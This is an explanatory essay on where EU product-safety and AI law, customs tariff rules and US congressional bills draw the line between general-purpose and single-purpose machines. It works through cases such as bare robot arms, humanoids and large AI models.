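# Where laws draw the line between general-purpose and purpose-built machines

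## What makes a machine general-purpose

A general-purpose machine can do many different jobs, or its owner can adapt it to do them without building a new machine. A bread slicer only slices bread, while a desktop computer can run accounts or games without its manufacturer needing to know which. Legislators have attached consequences to this difference in largely unrelated fields: factory machinery, humanoid robots, robot imports, artificial intelligence and the export of sensitive goods. Generality, the range of distinct tasks a machine can do or be adapted to do, is hard to measure, so legislators often use a proxy that officials can check more easily, such as the shape of a robot's body or the amount of computation used to train an AI model.

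Most product-safety law starts from a product's intended purpose, the use its maker states for it. The maker works out what can go wrong in that use, designs against it, tests the product and writes the instructions. Each of these steps is harder when the product has no single use. For example, the manufacturer of a robot arm cannot say whether the danger will come from welding sparks or a cutting blade if it does not know which tool the customer will attach to the arm.

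The same difficulty is greater with AI models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) starts with models that developers train to predict one outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. An evaluator of such a model knows what to measure and which inputs to expect, and a second evaluator can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no such target. People may use the same model to screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and fix code, and the possible harms (discrimination, unsuitable content, invented facts, security holes) have almost nothing in common. Rules written for the older, single-outcome models therefore fit general-purpose models poorly. The paper cites a New Mexico bill, HB 60, whose definition of AI includes models that generate content and which would require disclosure of the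 "factors in the data" behind an output. That requirement is sensible for a credit score with a known list of inputs, but it is hard to say what it would mean for a chatbot.

### Models, systems and robots

An AI model consists of an architecture, which is the layout of the computation, and parameters, which are the numbers set by training. A system is a model plus the other components that make it usable, including an interface for inputs and outputs. These definitions come from *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, finding 83 definitions of systems and related terms but only 43 of models. The distinction can determine who is responsible for a harm. In China's AlienChat case, a court convicted the developers of a chat application over obscene material.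 It placed the fault with them rather than the underlying model because components they had added at the system level had led the model to produce the material.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data. It can be used to fit the model to a specific task or to make it more useful in general, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A fine-tuned model may therefore be narrower or broader than the original.

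The standard vocabulary for robots, the International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with some autonomy that moves about, handles things or positions them. The definition includes the control system, meaning the hardware and software that monitor and steer the robot. The term "industrial robot" excludes the end effector, which is the tool at the end of the arm, such as a gripper, welding gun or spray gun. An "industrial robot system" comprises the robot, its end effector, any supporting equipment such as a weld controller, and a program for the task. Engineers therefore already have separate terms for an arm that could do many tasks and a finished machine that does one.

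Robots' control software used to be more specialized than their hardware. Researchers using machine learning trained a separate controller for each robot, task and environment. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) explains how robot control models differ. Developers take a model trained on images and text from the web and fine-tune it to output robot actions. At each step, the model receives camera images, an instruction in words and, for robots that handle objects, readings of the robot's joints and posture. It returns a short sequence of movements. Some open models can be fine-tuned on a single consumer graphics card, and some proprietary ones can control robots that clean unfamiliar homes. A software update can therefore change a robot's range of tasks without changing its hardware.

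### What generality is not

Four other properties tend to travel with generality, and legal drafting sometimes runs them together.

Dual use is the concept that matters for export control. A dual-use item can serve both civil and military ends, so even a very narrow instrument can qualify. Specialised AI tools in biology are a close parallel, although misuse is a broader idea than military use. BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the share of high-performing biological AI tools with misuse potential at 23%. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a specialised model that works with proteins, meets many of the criteria by which the EU AI Act identifies systemic risk, though it remains doubtful whether breadth within one scientific domain counts as generality.

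*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades autonomy, the ability to work without human intervention, separately from generality, each on a scale from 0 to 5. It gives a Waymo self-driving car 4 for autonomy but only 2 for generality, because the car handles only the tasks that driving requires. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for autonomy, because a person has to start each task and check the result, and 3 for generality. The grades are the authors' judgement, not measurements, but it would be hard to argue that the car is more general than ChatGPT-3.5 or less autonomous.

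*Industrial robots*, from the trade body the International Federation of Robotics, defines a machine as reprogrammable if its owner can change its motions without physical alteration, and as multipurpose if the owner can adapt it to a different application with physical alteration. A spot-welding robot in a car plant may get a new path for every new car body and still only weld. Reprogrammability separates robots from fixed automation, and IEEE's *Industrial robots* uses it to distinguish robots from the single-purpose transfer machine.

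Capability, finally, is how well a machine performs, which is different from generality, the range of tasks it can do. The program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it a 1 for generality because it plays no other game. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that a general-purpose model need not be among the most capable of its day. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) makes generality depend partly on capability by defining it as the breadth *and consistency* of performance across tasks. This is reasonable, because a machine that fails at most of the tasks it attempts has not shown much range.

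### Two attempts at a definition

The EU Council's 2022 draft of the AI Act described general-purpose AI as any system whose provider intends it to perform "generally applicable functions", such as image and speech recognition. Under that wording, a program that only recognises speech would be general-purpose. *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues, 2022) instead proposed defining a general-purpose AI system as one that can do, or be adapted to do, a variety of distinct tasks, even some that its developers did not deliberately train it to do. The distinction is whether developers choose the tasks before training, as with a fixed-purpose system, or find them afterwards.

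The proposal excludes image classifiers and speech recognisers, however many industries use them. It also excludes a voice assistant assembled from several single-task models if the assistant can do only the tasks its parts were trained for. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) later adopted the definition and the exclusion of fixed-purpose voice recognition.

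The definition has two weaknesses. It doesn't limit how much a model can be "adapted", and with enough new data and effort an engineer can retrain almost any neural network for something else. The clause about training also makes the classification depend on what the developer intended. If a company trains a robot on demonstrations of two hundred household chores and the robot can do only those, it falls outside the definition, although most people would call it a general-purpose household robot.

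*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) assesses four approaches a regulator could use to recognise "distinct tasks". It cites a survey of EU start-ups in which 45% said their systems were general-purpose under the draft wording and another 13% could not tell.

Counting tasks is the most direct way to judge whether a machine is general-purpose. One proposal would set the threshold at, for example, ten tasks from an official EU list. No such list existed, and the possible models for one differ greatly in how finely they divide tasks. The US occupational database O*NET has 19,500 task statements but also a coarser set of about 300 work activities, while the language-model benchmark BIG-bench has 213 tasks. O*NET even lists "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks. A threshold of ten means very little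 until someone decides how finely to divide tasks, and a developer who knows the threshold can avoid it by limiting a system to nine.

Counting tasks also ignores how well a system does them. A crude autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, but badly. The performance approach therefore counts a task only if the system does it well enough, as measured on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems). Many benchmarks exist, but a regulator must choose among them and set a pass mark, and to avoid scrutiny, developers may misrepresent what their systems can do. Benchmarks may also overstate a system's abilities. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some robot control models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

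The adaptability approach looks at how easily a system picks up a new task, ideally from a few examples or none. Uuk and colleagues illustrate it with AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had customised the language model GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. With the right prompts, players could still use GPT-3's other abilities, so a product labelled for a narrow use can contain a general model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports similar adaptability across robot bodies. Google DeepMind's control model adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. Of the four approaches, this one seems the most useful for hardware, because it also considers how little work the change takes.

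Emergence, the last approach, refers to abilities that appear only once a model reaches a certain scale. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP may do things that one trained with 10^20 cannot, and its developers may not know about all of them. Uuk and colleagues regard observed emergence as good evidence that a model is general-purpose, but they don't treat its absence as evidence that a model isn't. This makes emergence a poor test for regulators, who must also decide which models are not general-purpose.

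They recommend that crossing an agreed threshold on any one approach should be enough, though they think the four work best together. They do not say where the thresholds should lie, which is a large gap because a single loose threshold would make the whole rule loose.

### Design, capability and use

A legal test for whether a machine is general-purpose can depend on the machine's design, what it can do, or how people use it.

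Wang and colleagues define general-purpose AI mainly by its design, as a model that learned by self-supervision, for instance by filling in hidden words, and that nobody trained for a more specific task. They still count a general model as general-purpose if someone later fine-tunes it to make a single prediction. Facts about design are useful because they exist before the first sale, but the maker controls them and can write a narrow purpose into the manual of a machine that can do many things. Training compute is also a fact about how the model was made. Wang and colleagues grant that compute and model size are easy to define and measure, but consider them poor proxies for the many harms that different applications can cause.

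A capability test can classify the same fine-tuned model the opposite way. If the model has lost its other abilities, it is now narrow, whatever its origins. The purest capability test among the proposals Uuk and colleagues collected came from Moës, who suggested in 2022 that a system should count as general-purpose if it scores above a set percentage on an official European test of generality. Someone would have to build that test and keep it current, and the result would describe the system only as it was on the day it was tested.

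Harm depends most directly on how a machine is used, and Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators focus on use cases and their impact rather than on technical specifications. But manufacturers have to decide which rules to follow before they sell a machine and buyers start using it. A household robot that a laundry buys to fold towels all day would count as a towel-folding machine under this approach, even though its manufacturer may never know about the laundry.

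### Seven test machines

The differences between legal tests are clearest in concrete cases. The seven below include machines whose hardware and software differ in how general they are, and two that have no physical body.

| Machine | What it does as delivered | What a change could add |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm sold without a tool | Moves its wrist along programmed paths; does no useful job yet | Welding, painting or packing, depending on the tool and program |
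| The same arm fitted for welding | Welds particular parts | Other welds with a new program; other jobs only with a new tool |
| Camera-equipped robot vacuum | Cleans floors | Few other physical jobs; new software could put the camera to other uses |
| Two-armed robot on wheels with a household control model | Does varied chores on spoken or written instruction | More chores, through fine-tuning |
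| Humanoid whose software only moves pallets | Moves pallets | Many other jobs, with different software |
| Large speech-transcription model | Turns recorded speech into text | New languages or specialist vocabulary, through fine-tuning |
| Downloadable large language model | Writes, translates, summarises, answers questions and codes | A very wide range of further tasks, through prompting or fine-tuning |

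The two arms are physically identical up to the wrist. ISO calls the bare arm an industrial robot and the fitted arm an industrial robot system. An integrator, a company that builds components into a finished machine, usually does the fitting. The vacuum is highly autonomous but has only one job. It finds its own way around a home, connects to the household network and accepts commands from a phone.

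The household robot has a wheeled base, two arms with grippers, cameras and a robot control model. Such a robot is realistic, since *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026) describes how an existing control model, π0.5, has carried out multi-stage jobs in homes that were new to it. The pallet humanoid, by contrast, has a body fit for many jobs but software for only one. Bloomberg Law's *Why Humanoid Robots Will Soon Become the Ultimate AI Frontier* (2026) describes the appeal of humanoids as "one machine, many tasks", but that is a promise about humanoids in general, and a particular humanoid may not fulfil it. Parada writes that most robots still run pre-programmed or remotely operated routines for narrow, repetitive work, and a humanoid can run such routines too.

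The transcription model is large, took a great deal of compute to train, and serves courts, hospitals and television studios. It will count as general-purpose under a test based on the number of industries it serves, but not under one based on the number of tasks it performs. The language model's developer has published its parameters for anyone to download. Other companies can fine-tune it, build it into their own products and sell them, and the developer has no reliable way to find out what they have made.

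## Intended purpose and machines sold without one

European product law covered machines that could do many jobs long before anyone drafted a rule for general-purpose AI, and it did so without a separate category for them. Legislators assumed that every finished machine has a use, required its manufacturer to state that use, and treated a machine without one as unfinished.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, keeps this approach. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. The manufacturer's instructions must explain the machine's "intended and proper use", and a machine enters service when someone in the Union first uses it for its intended purpose. The Commission must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse when it decides which kinds of machine need stricter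 checks, but nobody can identify misuse without first knowing the intended use.

### A specific application

Under the Regulation, machinery is an assembly of "linked parts or components, at least one of which moves", with a drive system that does not run directly on human or animal effort. The parts must also be "joined together for a specific application". The consolidated Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, contains the same phrase (European Union, 2019). An earlier European Union directive listed "the processing, treatment, moving or packaging of a material" as examples of such applications.

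The Regulation defines 38 terms, but "specific application" is not one of them. The term seems to mean a kind of process, such as printing, lifting or welding. It can hardly mean a single job, because "packaging" already covers thousands of products. A 3D printer can make objects its manufacturer never imagined, yet the European Parliament's *Revision of the Machinery Directive (REFIT)* lists 3D printers and robots among the products the Directive covers. The Regulation also covers 3D printers, though it excludes other ordinary office machinery.

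Partly completed machinery is an assembly that is not yet machinery. Under the Regulation, it "cannot in itself perform a specific application", and its only intended use is to be combined with other machinery, partly completed machinery or equipment to form machinery. The Directive called such an assembly "almost machinery".

The European Commission's guide to the Directive distinguishes partly completed machinery from finished machines and components. A machine that can do its job but lacks its guards counts as a finished machine that breaks the rules, so nobody may sell it. Like partly completed machinery, ball bearings, valves and hydraulic cylinders have no specific application, but they are components and mostly fall outside the Directive. The same goes for an electric motor that its maker markets for a wide variety of uses. A component's breadth of use can therefore take it out of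 machinery law altogether, and the machine builder has to choose parts that are good enough.

### From bare arm to finished machine

The European Commission uses industrial robots as its example of partly completed machinery. A factory arm without an end effector has linked parts, some of which move, and a motor that drives them, so it meets the physical part of the definition of machinery. But it has no specific application, because it moves without welding, painting or packing anything. Its maker sells it for someone else to build into a larger machine, which satisfies the second part of the definition of partly completed machinery. The Commission writes that, in practice, a robot is complete only if it has an end effector and a control system and can perform a specific application by itself.

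The arm's maker therefore has lighter duties. Under the Directive, it does not have to meet all the essential health and safety requirements, which are the mandatory rules on design and construction. It must state which of them the arm meets in a "declaration of incorporation" and supply assembly instructions that explain how to build the arm in safely. The new Regulation keeps both documents, according to the list of its annexes in an overview by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency.

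A company that adds a welding gun, a program and guards to a robot arm creates the machinery, and so becomes its manufacturer. The European Union's definition of a manufacturer covers anyone who makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under their own name, such as an integrator that sells a finished welding cell. It also covers anyone who makes a product and puts it into service for their own use, such as a car factory that buys a bare arm and fits the gun itself. In both cases, the manufacturer has to make sure that the robot can do its job safely within the final machine.

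This is a sensible solution for an arm maker who cannot know which tool the customer will attach, because the main duties apply only once somebody does know. The Regulation also allows for machines that gain functions later. "Interchangeable equipment" is a device that an operator adds to a machine already in service to change its function or give it a new one, although a tool does not count. An unplanned change that makes a machine more dangerous may be a "substantial modification", which has its own legal consequences.

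### Does a humanoid have a specific application?

The arrangement for factory arms depends on the arm being sold incomplete. A household robot with a general control model arrives with its grippers, control system and software installed, so it can start work the same day, and there may be no integrator to decide what it is for.

If "a specific application" is read literally as exactly one, a humanoid built for many tasks is not machinery. It is not partly completed machinery either, since its maker does not intend it only for building into something else. Neither definition would then cover a heavy machine that moves among people, which legislators can hardly have wanted. The better reading is that a machine must be able to perform at least one specific application, which fits the Commission's test for industrial robots and the treatment of 3D printers. A versatile humanoid is then machinery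 with several applications, and its maker has to assess the risks of each.

The Regulation still counts an assembly as machinery when only the software for "the specific application foreseen by the manufacturer" is missing. A humanoid shipped without its pallet-moving program is therefore machinery, provided its maker foresees that it will move pallets. The status of a humanoid sold as a blank platform for buyers to program is less clear. Its maker foresees no particular application, and the buyer's program is hard to describe as machinery or equipment with which the robot is assembled. The Regulation excludes machines specially designed for research and temporary laboratory use, but that exclusion would not cover a platform on general sale.

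Intended purpose can also determine whether the Regulation applies. The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum that connects to the home network should qualify for this exclusion. The maker of a two-armed household robot might claim it too, but the claim would be much weaker if the company also sold the robot to hotels.

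Published advice on humanoids mostly starts from the job the robot will do. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a guide for industrial buyers in which conformity depends on a robot's actual use, not its appearance or technology. The same humanoid may come under different standards on a production line and as a service robot. The guide's advice is to decide where the robot will work, what it will do and whom it will meet before talking to a manufacturer. This helps a factory with a particular job in mind, but it doesn't help the manufacturer much, which must show conformity before it knows all its buyers.

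Standards bodies have not yet filled the gap. According to the guide, none of five ISO texts on the safety of humanoids and legged robots had been published. The closest match for a humanoid walking around a factory was ISO 25785-1, on industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, and it had no publication date. A new edition of ISO 13482, on service robots, was awaiting final approval.

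The legal analysis *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* notes that the Regulation addresses autonomy and self-evolving behaviour, but concludes that the law does not regulate robots comprehensively. Manufacturers must assess risks over the machine's whole life, including the ways they intend it to evolve. For a robot that learns new chores through updates, what the assessment must cover will depend largely on how much of that learning its maker can be said to have intended.

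### Multipurpose robots in standards and customs

Engineers do not regard the lack of a single application as a defect. ISO's robot vocabulary standard, ISO 8373, defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator that users can program in three or more axes. A bare arm is a complete industrial robot under this standard but an incomplete machine under EU law. These classifications are compatible because the standard defines a type of product, while the law determines when someone must take responsibility for the safety of the whole machine. "Multipurpose" means adaptable to other uses through physical alteration, so an arm fitted for welding still qualifies, since its owner could replace the welding gun. The term fits a humanoid less well if it switches from laundry to dishes with no physical change.

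Customs officers draw a similar line to determine the duty on a machine, which depends on its tariff code. The Harmonized System, the international list of goods on which most countries base their tariffs, generally classifies machines by function. Welding machines belong in heading 8515 and lifting and handling machines in 8428. Heading 8479 takes machines with an individual function that no other heading covers, including "general purpose machines" that would fit two or more headings equally well.

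Within that heading, subheading 8479.50 covers industrial robots "not elsewhere specified or included". Under the official explanatory note, reproduced in findhs.codes' *HTS Code for industrial robots*, the heading includes an industrial robot only if it can perform "a variety of functions simply by using different tools". A robot specifically designed for one function goes under the heading for that function. Explanatory notes are not binding, but US officials routinely rely on them.

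U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Internal Advice 16/98* (1999) applied the rule to ABB robots. It placed a robot and its controller under the heading for welding machines if the robot had an arc-welding tool, for example, and placed a robot without a tool under subheading 8479.50. ABB's lawyers had argued that the intended end use should decide both cases. The agency disagreed, because what a bare robot could do depended on the tool added later.

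The agency later modified that ruling, and in *Industrial Robots With Stand-Alone Controller* (2002) it classified some bare arms from Motoman differently. A chip in each robot's controller permanently configured it for welding or for handling materials, and the agency classified the robots by those functions. It also noted that the missing tools were a small part of the finished robot's value. So a program can make an arm single-purpose for customs before anyone attaches a tool, at least if the program is permanent.

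In *Information for ruling 600010841* (2024), Britain's HMRC applied the rule to a manufacturing cell whose robot carries several interchangeable tools to lay wire, deposit polymer and place connectors. It classified the cell under subheading 8479.50.

In two rulings, U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified humanoid robots as "other" machines under 8479.89 rather than as industrial robots under 8479.50. The first, *Request for Internal Advice on Tariff Classification of the SoftBank PEPPER Robot* (2020), concerned a wheeled humanoid that greets customers. Its importer, SoftBank, wanted it classified as demonstration equipment or as a computer. The agency rejected both classifications, the former partly because users could reprogram the robot for other work. It instead classified Pepper by its individual function, which it decided was "mimicking human speech and expressions as prompted".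 The second ruling, *The tariff classification of robotic platforms from China* (2025), put two AgiBot humanoids and two robot dogs in the same category. The agency did not explain in either ruling why these robots are not industrial robots. One possible reason is that they change jobs mainly through software, while the explanatory note refers to changing tools. China has created a tariff category for "intelligent bionic robots", according to Pandaily's *China Adds Multiple New Robot Tariff Codes in 2026 Tariff Adjustment* (2025).

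The five physical test machines would probably fare as follows.

| Machine | EU Machinery Regulation | Customs heading |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm without a tool | Partly completed machinery | 8479.50, unless a permanent program fixes its function |
| Arm fitted for welding | Machinery | 8515, welding machines |
| Robot vacuum | Excluded as a domestic appliance | 8508, vacuum cleaners |
| Two-armed household robot | Machinery, unless it counts as a domestic appliance | 8479.89, other machines |
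| Pallet-moving humanoid | Machinery | 8428 or 8479.89 |

The pallet humanoid is the hardest for customs to classify. If officials go by what it does on arrival, it resembles the box-handling robot in *The tariff classification of an unloading robot system from South Korea* (2025), which the US agency classified as handling machinery. But it resembles AgiBot's humanoids if they go by what its owner could program it to do.

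### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU AI Act extends the concept of intended purpose to software. The provider sets an AI system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use, through the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. This purpose largely determines whether the system is "high-risk" and subject to the Act's strictest requirements for permitted systems.

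The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways an AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a product under listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. After a postponement in July 2026, the rules for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027 and those for products from 2 August 2028.

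The second route is easy to apply to a system with one purpose. A program that ranks job applicants is on the list, while one that suggests recipes is not, even if both run on the same language model. A chatbot that can do either is harder to classify. According to the Commission, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

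Machinery law treats a product without a specific application as unfinished until someone completes it. The Commission's draft guidelines do nearly the opposite, treating a product meant for everything as having every purpose, including dangerous ones. The law firm PLMJ fairly observes that this blurs the line between intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use *outside* the intended purpose. But a stricter reading would let a company advertise a product for any task and avoid the consequences with a disclaimer. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026, but even those would not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Whatever purpose the original provider chooses, a company that later gives the system a high-risk purpose can become its provider.

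For robots, the first route matters more. The European Commission's draft describes two ways AI can be a safety component. The provider may intend the system to prevent or reduce danger, as with software that stops a machine when a person comes too close. The other way depends on what happens if the system fails. Software that tunes a gas heater for efficiency has no safety purpose, but it would be a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide to form. Software that only schedules the heating would not be a safety component.

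The second test, which concerns the effects of a failure, matters for products such as a household robot's control model. Its provider intends it to fold laundry and load dishwashers, which is not a safety function, but a bad movement could injure someone. A provider can word the intended purpose to suit itself, but it has much less control over what a failure would do.

Legislators have since tightened the intent test. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains in its preamble that a safety function must be an intended purpose chosen by the provider. Functions that serve solely for automation, convenience or user assistance do not qualify. The amendment also takes machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead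 write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation through secondary legislation. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, cautions that the effect will depend on what that legislation contains. It is therefore not yet clear exactly which AI requirements the household robot will have to meet.

### The exemption for narrow tasks

The Act does give some weight to narrowness. Under Article 6(3), a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing decisions. It must also meet one of four conditions. The first is that the provider intends it to perform "a narrow procedural task". Examples in the preamble include turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and spotting duplicate applications.

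The other conditions cover systems that improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people always remains high-risk if its use is on the list, even if it meets one of these conditions. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before it sells the system and, as HumanXAI (2026) notes, register it in an EU database. The exemption does not apply to the product-safety route, so the maker of a robot's safety component cannot use it.

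"Narrow" describes the task, not the model. Suppose an employer records job interviews and uses the large transcription model to turn them into text. The provider has a good case for the exemption, however much compute the model took to train, because the model only produces a transcript and people still judge the candidates. A general chatbot could produce the same transcript, but it could also score the candidates if the employer asked. To have an equally good case, its provider would need to limit the product to transcription in both its design and its marketing.

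## Humanoid and multifunctional robots in bills

EU machinery law starts from a machine's purpose, while members of the US Congress who want to keep out robots from China and other rival countries have mostly started from how the machine looks or moves. Some of their bills would stop federal agencies from buying such robots, and one could close the American market to them. Each restriction depends on who made the robot and whether it is a type the bill covers, but only the second condition concerns whether the robot is general-purpose.

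None of these bills defines a "general-purpose robot". Section 163 of the House's defence bill for 2027 comes closest, covering robots designed for "general-purpose interaction". A Senate bill to support the robotics industry also refers to "multi-functional" devices. Otherwise the drafters rely on proxies such as a human shape or the number of legs.

The sponsors' main worry is security. Robbins (2026), who heads a trade association for uncrewed vehicles, told a House subcommittee that connected Chinese robots are mobile, carry many sensors and can act physically, while Chinese law compels their makers to cooperate with state intelligence. He warned of exposed data, access to sensors and remote disruption. A robot doesn't need legs to pose any of these dangers, and generality matters only to some of them. A hijacked robot that can do many things could cause more kinds of damage, but a single-purpose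 robot with a camera can be used for spying just as well.

### The four-part test for a humanoid

Senators Cassidy and Coons introduced the Humanoid ROBOT Act in November 2025. The text, the U.S. Senate's *ROBOT Act of 2025* (2025), defines a humanoid robot as an autonomous or semi-autonomous machine that meets all of four conditions:

- it uses integrated artificial intelligence systems;
- its body simulates the human form, "including a head, torso, arms, and legs", or has any configuration that "resembles a human silhouette";
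- it can perform "tasks associated with human activities"; and
- it can communicate interactively, using language processing to understand spoken or written commands.

The third condition sets no number or range of tasks, although it sounds like a test of generality. Vacuuming a floor and moving a pallet are both human activities. Almost any useful robot would meet this condition, so the body and language conditions mostly determine which robots qualify.

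The two-armed household robot takes spoken or written instructions, which satisfies the language condition. It is much less clear whether it has a human form, because it has wheels instead of legs. In *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026), the think tank Foundation for American Innovation lists four such robots already on the market: Dexmate's Vega, Sunday's Memo, AGIBOT's G2 and Unitree's G1-D. It argues that courts would have to decide whether these robots resemble a human silhouette, although they could leak data or let in a remote attacker just as easily as a robot with legs. A manufacturer could also weaken the resemblance at little cost, for example by mounting the cameras on a plain pole instead of a head.

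The pallet-moving humanoid's body fits the definition, but if the robot takes its orders from warehouse software and cannot understand a sentence, it isn't a humanoid robot under the bill. Its maker could add language understanding later with an update. That update would not undo a federal agency's lawful purchase, because the bill bans agencies from signing or renewing a contract to obtain a humanoid. The ban on federal contractors covers use, however, so a contractor might have to take the same robot off a government job after the update.

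The definition also matters to American robot makers. The bill would extend national-security review of foreign investment to any stake, even a non-controlling one, that an investor from a listed country takes in a US business that develops or makes humanoid robots. The parties would have to file a declaration. A start-up building wheeled two-armed robots would therefore need to know whether its product has a human silhouette before it accepted money from such an investor.

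### Counting limbs

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act of 2026* (2026) in June. The bill defines a "humanoid or quadruped robot" as a mechanical device whose body uses "2 or 4 articulated limbs for locomotion, navigation, or movement on the ground". The device must also operate at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, whether autonomously, on commands or in response to sensor data. The definition does not mention the robot's silhouette.

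The definition doesn't mention arms, a head, artificial intelligence or tasks. A pair of mechanical legs with a camera on top would count, but the household robot would not, because it rolls. The pallet humanoid would count regardless of its software. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the wording excludes six-legged robots as well as wheeled ones.

The bill also covers software for these robots, but only if it is "designed to control such robot" and comes from a company with the specified links to a country of concern. That wording is easy enough to apply to a program written for one humanoid, but less clear for a general robot control model that can run on wheeled, legged and fixed bodies. The sensible reading is that such a model qualifies if its developer meant it to work on legged robots, among others.

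If the agencies did nothing, a robot's limb count and its maker's connections would be enough under the bill to keep it off the market. A national security agency would have one year to decide whether such robots pose an unacceptable risk. If it found that they did, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have to put them on its Covered List within 30 days. If no agency decided in time, the FCC would have to add all of them. Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) explains that listed equipment cannot get the authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them.

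Moolenaar offered a new version for the defence bill within weeks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) replaces two or four limbs with "1 or more articulated limbs, or a combination of articulated limbs and wheels". The new wording covers the six-legged robot and a robot dog with wheels at the ends of its legs. The defined term is still "humanoid or quadruped robot", although a one-legged hopping machine would meet the definition.

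It is harder to tell whether the redraft covers the household robot, which has both articulated limbs and wheels. The body must use the combination "for locomotion, navigation, or movement on the ground", but this robot moves only on its wheels and uses its arms to fold laundry. On a strict reading, the redraft still doesn't cover it. A government lawyer might reply that the robot uses its arms for navigation if it opens doors with them to get through a house. This argument seems strained, and a drafter who wanted to cover wheeled robots with arms could have done so much more simply.

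### The text the House passed

The House passed its version of the annual defence policy bill, H.R. 8800, on 22 July 2026. According to Cleary Trade Watch, the robot provision is section 163, titled the "Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act". Both this title and that of Moolenaar's bill, the "Guarding the U.S. against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act", shorten to GUARD Act, but the two texts define the robots they cover quite differently.

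Bill Sponsor, a website that reproduces bills, carries the definition from the version that the House committee reported in June. Cleary Trade Watch quotes two exclusions from section 163 that match that version word for word, so the definition probably survived unchanged. It covers a commercially available robotic system that:

- "is designed for general-purpose interaction within human-occupied environments";
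- has "articulated upper extremities capable of dexterous manipulation";
- can operate autonomously or semi-autonomously using artificial intelligence or machine learning; and
- has a network connection, wired or wireless.

The section calls this a "covered humanoid robotic system", but the definition does not require legs, a head or a human outline. The household robot fits the definition because its makers designed it for varied work in homes and it has arms with grippers. It would be a humanoid under section 163, but neither a humanoid nor a quadruped under Moolenaar's original bill.

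"General-purpose interaction" has no definition of its own. It might mean handling many kinds of object or dealing with people in many situations, and a robot could be good at one and useless at the other. The word "designed" is also hard to apply to the pallet humanoid, because its body suits general work among people but its software, which is also part of the system, is for moving pallets. If the maker's documents describe only warehouse work, the company can fairly argue that it designed a pallet mover. That argument is weak if the company promises in its sales brochure to add more skills later. The robot might also fall outside the definition if it has simple clamps instead of hands, since clamps are hardly capable of dexterous manipulation.

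Section 163 excludes industrial systems "permanently installed in controlled manufacturing environments", robots that cannot connect to a network, and regulated assistive medical devices. The first exclusion covers a robot arm bolted to the factory floor but not a humanoid that walks around the factory. The second follows from the sponsors' security concerns, since a robot without a network connection is difficult to control from abroad.

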